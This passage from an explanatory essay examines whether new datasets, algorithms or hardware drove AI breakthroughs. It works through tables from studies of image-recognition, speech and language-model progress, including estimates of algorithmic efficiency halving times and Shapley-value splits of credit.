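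The gap was even wider for spontaneous speech. On the Switchboard telephone calls, a leading recogniser got 43% of the words wrong, compared with 4% for human transcribers. In another experiment, speakers held a conversation and later read out a transcript of it. The recogniser's error rate was 52.6% for the conversation and 28.8% for the reading, so success on read speech is a poor guide to performance on conversation. Switchboard was about four years old when Lippmann wrote. Microsoft first claimed human-level performance on these calls in 2016, when the collection was 24 years old.

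The translation row has a different problem. Google's result came from a yearly evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Teams could use only texts distributed by the Linguistic Data Consortium in one track, and any public text from before December 2004 in the other. NIST (2005) scored translations from 0 to 1 by how many word sequences they shared with human translations.

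| Language | Google, shared texts | Google, any public text | Best rival, shared texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.5131 | 0.5137 | 0.4657 |
| Chinese | 0.3531 | 0.3516 | 0.3073 |

Google led by a wide margin when it used only texts available to its rivals, and its results were about the same when it could use more. Its lead must have come mostly from its methods or its computers. The Google researcher Och (2005) wrote in *The machines do the translating* that the company's computing infrastructure made it easy to run many experiments and work with huge datasets. The dataset in the table is also doubtful, because the rules excluded text from 2005 and 1.8 trillion tokens is the size of a collection that Google researchers used in work published in 2007. Data still mattered, since every statistical system learned from existing translations, but access to newer data did not decide the contest.

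The Arcade Learning Environment, in the Atari row, is a simulator rather than a collection of examples. DeepMind's program chose its own moves, and the simulator returned the next screen and the score. Computing power and time limited how much data the program could generate this way. The simulator was two years old at the time, but most of the games dated from the late 1970s and the 1980s.

### The missing column for hardware

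The essay mentions hardware only in passing, for example in a remark that researchers optimise old algorithms "for the available hardware of the day". But hardware mattered in several of the six cases. Deep Blue searched for moves with custom-built chess chips, and Watson ran on 90 servers with 2,880 processor cores. Research teams usually buy recent computers, so a column for hardware would probably have contained low numbers too. By Wissner-Gross's reasoning, hardware would then have limited progress as much as data.

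*Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argues that neural networks could not have reached their current performance earlier, even with the data available, because computers were too slow. This argument also weakens the forecast of breakthroughs coming ten times faster. The table gives the age of each dataset when the breakthrough came, but an earlier dataset would not necessarily have led to success as quickly. If ImageNet had appeared in 1995, researchers would still have had to wait for faster chips.

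Hardware has no publication date, so it is hard to say when enough computation became available. The two graphics cards that trained AlexNet in 2012 cost about $1,000. If computation becomes ten times cheaper every five years, as Schmidhuber estimates, equally fast hardware would have cost about $10,000 in 2007 and $100,000 in 2002. By this rough estimate, a rich laboratory could have afforded the computation before ImageNet existed, although it would have had to write its own software for a large cluster of machines. This favours Wissner-Gross's explanation for object recognition.

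### Adding the speech results of 2009 and 2011

Wissner-Gross left out the first successes of deep networks in speech recognition, where the datasets were old. The Linguistic Data Consortium had distributed TIMIT for 16 years by the time of the 2009 result. Switchboard's current edition was 14 years old in 2011, and the original was 19. Under his rule for algorithms, backpropagation dates from 1986, so it was 23 years old in 2009 and 25 in 2011.

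| Advances included | Average age of algorithm | Average age of dataset |
|---|---|---|
| The original six | 18.2 | 2.7 |
| The six, TIMIT and Switchboard | 19.6 | 5.8 |
| The same, without the 1994 speech and Atari rows | 20.7 | 6.8 |
| The same, with Wikipedia and Switchboard dated to their first versions | 20.7 | 9.2 |

Adding two rows doubles the average age of the datasets, so the sixfold ratio is not stable. The median age, however, only rises from 2.5 to 3.5 years, since most of the rows have not changed. Picking two cases because their datasets were old is also no fairer than the original selection. AlexNet would add a young dataset, and the Swiss digit networks of 2010 would add one that was 12 years old. With both added to the eight earlier rows, the averages are 20.4 years for algorithms and 6.0 years for datasets.

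The algorithm is older than the dataset in all ten cases, but that depends on what counts as the algorithm. The speech researchers of 2009 and 2011 considered unsupervised pre-training essential. Dated from its introduction in 2006, the algorithms were three and five years old, much younger than the recordings. Pre-training later proved largely unnecessary, but the researchers could not have known that from the dates.

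The dates support a more modest claim, that publishing a new basic idea is rarely the last step towards a celebrated AI advance, since the idea is usually one or two decades old by the time the advance succeeds. This agrees with Hinton's view that backpropagation was already good enough in 1986. The last step may be a new dataset, but it may also be faster hardware or a series of smaller algorithmic improvements. The case for data is strongest where a system needs knowledge or variety that no program can generate, such as facts for a quiz show or photographs of a thousand kinds of object.

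Wissner-Gross also went beyond his six cases and suggested that existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to write long creative works at a human level, pass standardised exams, or even pass the Turing test, if researchers trained them on the right data. Language models trained on huge amounts of text have since passed many such exams and convinced judges in Turing tests that they were human. He was right that text would be very valuable. But these models use the transformer, a network design from 2017, and far more computation than anyone used for a network in 2016, so their success doesn't show that data was the only thing missing.

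### What a fair test would need

A better test would choose its cases by a rule fixed in advance. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, a study of algorithms for standard computing problems such as sorting, does this by including only families of algorithms discussed in at least one of 57 textbooks. This gave 128 families, averaging 6.2 algorithms each. The study does not compare algorithms with data, but a similar rule could select AI advances. The rule would not be enough on its own, because textbooks also tend to cover ideas that succeeded.

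The test would therefore also have to start from datasets, for example by taking every dataset released in a given year and recording whether a large improvement followed. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) comes closer to this because it plots each language benchmark's release year against the remaining gap between machines and people, and it includes benchmarks that machines had not yet mastered. Machines had matched or beaten people on two large benchmarks from 2016, while researchers seemed to have lost interest in another from the same year. Performance was highest on benchmarks with more than 100,000 examples, which fits Wissner-Gross's hypothesis, although large benchmarks may also attract more research.

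Each dataset would need to be followed for the same number of years after its release. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found that programs scored closer to the maximum on the older ones. A comparison that mixed old and new datasets would wrongly count some of the new ones as failures.

The dating rule would have to treat algorithms and datasets alike, using either the first version of each or the version in the winning system. Hardware could have a date too, such as the first year the training run would have cost less than a fixed sum. None of these studies has all these features, and even a test that did would show only which ingredient arrived last. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* instead estimates the contributions of algorithms, compute and data from the performance of about a hundred image-recognition models.

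## Statistical estimates of what drove progress after 2012

The experiments on AlexNet and the digit networks changed one thing at a time. Statistical studies instead compare many published networks that differ in several ways at once, and estimate how much of the difference in performance comes from compute, data and better methods. OpenAI published a simpler study first, and Epoch AI later estimated the contributions of all three.

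### What AlexNet's accuracy cost seven years later

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much computation later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. They set the target at a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, which a standard copy of AlexNet reached after 90 passes through the contest images. For each of fifteen other designs, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes needed to reach the target.

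| Network | Operations per image (billions) | Passes needed | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.77 | 90 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 7.98 | 12 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.86 | 8 | 2.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 2.00 | 8 | 4.3 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 0.14 | 20 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 0.39 | 4 | 44 |

The number of images is the same for every network and cancels out, so the saving for EfficientNet, a design from 2019, is

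(0.77 × 90) / (0.39 × 4) ≈ 44

A factor of 44 is about 2^5.5, so the compute needed halved about five and a half times in seven years, or about once every 15 months. Hernandez and Brown put the halving time at 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, which OpenAI takes as a doubling of transistor density every two years, gives a factor of 2^3.5 ≈ 11. Multiplied together, the two factors made it nearly 500 times cheaper to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

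The figure of 44 is rough. AlexNet came within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62 passes, and the figure would have been 30 if training had stopped there. Hernandez and Brown also reduced the step size smoothly when training the later networks, which often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. The measure excludes any accuracy gained beyond AlexNet's level. VGG-11 needed more compute than AlexNet to reach that level, although it ended up much more accurate.

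Hernandez and Brown attribute the savings to batch normalisation, connections that skip layers, sparser connections, automated searches for good designs and a better choice of network size. They did not measure most of these separately. Shrinking a ResNet to suit this modest target cut compute by a factor of 2.1, a surprisingly large effect for a change in size alone.

Comparing 44 with 11 understates compute's contribution relative to that of algorithms, because Moore's law covers only the efficiency of the chips. Laboratories also bought more chips and ran them for longer. Hernandez and Brown cite an estimate that the largest AI training runs used 300,000 times more compute in 2018 than in 2012, while algorithmic efficiency improved 25-fold by 2018. They think 25 is probably too low for the most advanced systems, but the gain would have to be 12,000 times larger to match the growth in compute.

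### An equation with compute, data and date

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, the paper behind Epoch AI's summary, did not choose a target accuracy. They recorded the accuracy, training compute, number of training images and date of each network, and fitted one equation to all of them:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

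D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)

P is the share of test images that a network gets right on its first guess, so the error is 1 − P. The function σ is the S-shaped logistic curve that older networks used in their units, and it keeps both factors between 0 and 1. Compute and data are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used, so both logarithms are 0 for AlexNet. Because the equation multiplies the two factors, a low value of either one limits accuracy. For example, if σ(D) is 0.86, no amount of compute can raise accuracy above 86%.

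Putting a few cases into the equation shows what the fitted numbers mean.

| Case | σ(C) | σ(D) | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet in 2012 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 61% |
| Ten times the compute | 0.78 | 0.86 | 66% |
| Ten times the images | 0.71 | 0.87 | 62% |
| Methods of 2017, AlexNet's compute and images | 0.84 | 0.87 | 73% |

According to the equation, five years of new methods added 12 or 13 points, and matching that gain with 2012 methods would have taken about 300 times the compute. Ten times as many images would have added only about one point. But this estimate holds compute fixed, so the network would have to be smaller or go through each image a tenth as often. In earlier experiments with more images, such as Google's with 300 million, much of the benefit came from longer training.

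The equation represents all algorithms by the date alone, which captures whatever improved over time apart from compute and the number of images. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the part of growth that measured inputs don't explain. Erdil and Besiroglu note that their estimate therefore includes better GPU software libraries. Faster code belongs with compute, so including it makes the contribution of algorithms look somewhat too large.

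### The nine-month halving time and its uncertainty

In the fitted equation, doubling compute adds 0.154 × ln 2 ≈ 0.107 to C, and each year adds 0.159. New methods therefore match a doubling of compute in 0.107 / 0.159 ≈ 0.67 years, which makes the halving time about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu also refitted the equation to 100 random resamples of their networks and got an average halving time of nine months, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 months.

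Because the savings compound, small differences in halving time within that interval lead to large differences in total savings. The next table shows the totals that the unrounded halving times imply over the seven years that Hernandez and Brown studied.

| Halving time | Saving in compute after seven years |
|---|---|
| 3.55 months | 13 million |
| 8.95 months | 670 |
| 25.4 months | 10 |

The study's interval includes the possibility that algorithms improved slightly more slowly than chips did under Moore's law. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold saving in training compute is also well inside the interval, so the two studies do not conflict.

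The estimates are uncertain partly because most of the networks date from the later years, and because several quite different sets of numbers fit the data almost equally well. Erdil and Besiroglu had to assume a constant rate of improvement because they could not tell from the data whether progress sped up or slowed down.

The equation also treats all networks from the same year as equally advanced. Anson Ho, who made this assumption in his own study of language models, calls it "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He reports Parker Whitfill's calculation that the true rate of improvement could be up to nine times slower than the study estimated. That correction does not carry over directly to image networks, but estimates for them could have the same bias if the laboratories with the most compute also had the best methods.

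### How the credit divides

Erdil and Besiroglu used the equation to predict the effect of changing compute, data and date one at a time from an older network's values to a newer one's. They then calculated each factor's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all possible orders of the changes. BiT-L and ViT-e are later networks that Google first trained on much larger collections than the contest set.

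| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | none |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to BiT-L | 31% | 47% | 22% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |

Across all the comparisons, the estimated share of progress due to algorithms ranges from 25 to 71%, and the share due to compute from 29 to 50%. The share due to data is 12 to 28% where the number of images grew, and zero where it stayed the same. These ranges show how much the estimates depend on which two networks are compared. They leave out the statistical uncertainty in the fitted numbers, so each share is less certain than the table suggests.

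Algorithms matter most in the comparisons that end with the ResNet designs of the mid-2010s, and compute and data matter more afterwards. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that algorithms and compute were about equally important overall. This is a fair summary of the table, but a different choice of networks could have made either look more important.

They also found that new methods mainly saved compute. The algorithmic contribution from better use of compute was four to eleven times larger than that from better use of images. This may not hold for 2012, because dropout and random cropping helped AlexNet get more out of a limited set of images.

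### How closely error follows compute

Neil Thompson and his colleagues asked a narrower question in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They plotted the error of 51 ImageNet networks against the number of operations in one pass through each network, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

log₁₀(error) = −0.51 − 0.11 × log₁₀(compute)

Using ten times as much compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.11) ≈ 0.78, a 22% reduction. Halving the error takes more than 500 times as much compute.

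Compute explains 43% of the variation in error between the networks. Adding the date to the equation explains another 12%, and implies that three years of new methods reduce error as much as a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given error halves about every 11 months, which is between the other two estimates.

The 43% measures how closely the networks follow the line, not compute's share of the credit for progress. Even with the date included, 45% of the variation remains unexplained, and the equation leaves out the length of training and the number of images. Still, differences in network size predict much of the variation in accuracy, even without any information about design.

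None of these estimates covers speech recognition. Thompson and his colleagues looked for papers with results on Switchboard, but too few reported how much computation they had used.

### An estimate from 2013

Grace (2013) made a similar comparison in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, before most of this progress happened. She found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. Chess programs, for example, had improved by about fifty rating points a year for four decades, and hardware seemed to account for roughly half of this. Her estimates also covered Go, physics simulations and optimisation problems. She warned that researchers tend to report on problems where progress has been fast.

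Machine learning was one of her six fields, but she had only accuracy trends for it and could not separate the effects of algorithms and hardware. Her figure of 50 to 100% is therefore weak evidence about neural networks. She also collected some estimates of how more data would affect the older speech recognisers. Their errors had fallen steadily with each doubling of the training recordings, and if that trend continued, they would need between 600,000 and 10 million hours of speech to reach zero errors.

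Her report also quotes a 2013 email in which LeCun called AlexNet's method "my good old convolutional net" with a few tricks, and credited its success to "a ridiculously efficient implementation on GPUs". The fast code let the team train a network in about a week, and they spent eight months trying out settings and tricks. Compute therefore made a large network practical and also helped the team find out which methods worked. Thompson and his colleagues suggest the same for later progress. In a statistical study, methods found through such experiments would count as algorithmic progress.

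### Studies that begin after the breakthrough

The two studies that start from AlexNet measure progress after the breakthrough, so they cannot show what caused it. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge this limit. No earlier system had reached AlexNet's accuracy, so they had no earlier figure to compare its training compute with. They believe AlexNet was a large advance in efficiency, and suggest that new abilities in general might represent a hundredfold gain or more, but they did not try to measure AlexNet's gain.

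The compute that AlexNet saved over earlier methods would be difficult to measure even in principle. The measurement requires an older system that reaches the same accuracy with more compute, and the best hand-designed systems of 2012 had gained only a few points in two years. The saving would be infinite if no amount of compute could have brought those systems to AlexNet's accuracy.

Erdil and Besiroglu found a milder form of this problem in later networks. They calculated halving times of 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, 5.4 months for 84%, and 0.7 months for 88%. At higher targets, extra compute helps the older methods less, so more of the progress seems to come from algorithms.

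Erdil and Besiroglu's equation is also unreliable for methods that predate their data. For a network with AlexNet's compute and images but the methods of 1989, it predicts an accuracy of about 5%. This is clearly wrong, because a small copy of AlexNet with the older hyperbolic tangent units classified 40% of images correctly, and removing dropout and the large layers it made usable lowered the accuracy of an early version of AlexNet by only six percentage points. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves warn against using the equation far outside the range of their data. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017), a review of many benchmarks, calls deep learning a discontinuous advance in both image and speech recognition, and a smooth trend fitted to the years after such a jump is a poor guide to the jump itself.

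The other serious limitation is that most of the networks trained on the same 1.28 million images. If all of them had, the logarithm of data would be 0 throughout, and the equation could not estimate the effect of data. Data accounts for none of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 because the dataset did not change, although both networks would have done far worse with a few thousand images. Erdil and Besiroglu had so little information about the effect of data that they had to add a mild assumption in favour of small effects. Without it, about one in twenty resamples gave unrealistic estimates of data's effect.

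### Gains that grow with compute

A single halving time implies that a better method is worth the same multiple of compute at every scale, but the multiple may vary. In a hypothetical case where an old method halves its error with every hundredfold increase in compute and a new one with every tenfold increase, the multiple would grow with scale.

| Error | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Saving |
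|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The new method saves nothing for a laboratory with one unit of compute, but saves a factor of 1,000 for one with 1,000 units. If laboratories moved from 10 units to 1,000 over several years, the saving would rise from 10 to 1,000. A study that used the date as a proxy for algorithmic progress would then report a hundredfold improvement in algorithms, even though nobody had invented anything new in that period.

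*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and his colleagues, presents evidence that something like this happened in language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had applied Erdil and Besiroglu's approach to more than 200 such models and estimated that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the individual improvements behind that number, Gundlach's team trained small models with and without many of the changes from the period. They found that together these changes made training less than ten times more efficient.

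Most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for came from replacing the LSTM, a recurrent network, with the transformer. In their experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high level of error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending this trend to 2023 levels of compute, they estimated that switching to an early transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350. A better balance between network size and the amount of text reduced it by a further factor of 3.7 at that scale. Measured in logarithms, these two changes make up 88% of the total estimated gain.

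The large savings are extrapolations. Epoch AI objects that the experiments with LSTMs stopped below 10^17 operations, about five orders of magnitude short of the scale that the study's conclusions cover. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the result considerably. There is better evidence that the saving grows within the range they tested.

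This is a study of language models after 2012, so it can only suggest what to look for in the earlier period. Image recognition shows some signs of the same pattern. ReLUs, for example, helped a small copy of AlexNet much more than Karpathy's digit network. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that Karpathy also tried a miniature vision transformer with the same compute as the 1989 network, and it performed poorly. If the advantage of deep convolutional networks also grew with scale, faster chips made the algorithm more valuable, and that extra value came from the chips and the algorithm together.

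*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. Karpathy's digit experiment contradicts this for the early networks, because later methods improved the 1989 network without making it larger.

### Better data in place of better algorithms

Some of the progress that studies credit to algorithms may come from better data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that recent language models have changed little in design, while their training text has become much more carefully selected and closer to the tasks used to test the models. He admits he has no detailed evidence and proposes an experiment that trains old and new designs on old and new datasets.

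For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han took one model design and one public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained a model for each of the 49 combinations, and tested the models mostly with multiple-choice questions. At their largest scale, 10^19 operations, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and the newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

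The two factors multiply to about 44, but the yearly rate that Patel and Han report compounds to an efficiency gain of only about 15 times between the oldest design and data and the newest. The gains from better data and better designs therefore seem to overlap, as they did in Karpathy's digit experiment. Patel and Han also expect careful selection of text to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer material as well. They think the main value of new designs may have been to make training possible at a larger scale.

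Their result is compatible with the large gain from the transformer in Gundlach's study, because every design they tested was already a transformer. Their experiment therefore left out the biggest change in design, much as the vision studies leave out AlexNet. Gundlach and colleagues did not experiment with datasets, and Fogelson, a co-author, denies that they attribute their unexplained gains to data. They also measured how well a model predicts text, which differs from how well it answers questions.

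For image networks, better data is a less likely explanation of the gains. ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 trained on the same contest images as AlexNet, so the 65 to 71% that Erdil and Besiroglu credit to algorithms can't include better photographs or labels, though the comparison also can't measure the effect of data. For the later Google networks, the share credited to algorithms could include better data, because the equation includes the number of training images but not the quality of the images or labels.

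Among studies from the time of the breakthroughs, the speech comparison by Maas and his colleagues is the closest to Patel and Han's experiment. In that comparison, the change of method contributed about four times as much as the extra data. The result for language models was the opposite, perhaps because the newer text collections were better as well as larger, while the extra speech was no better than the original recordings.
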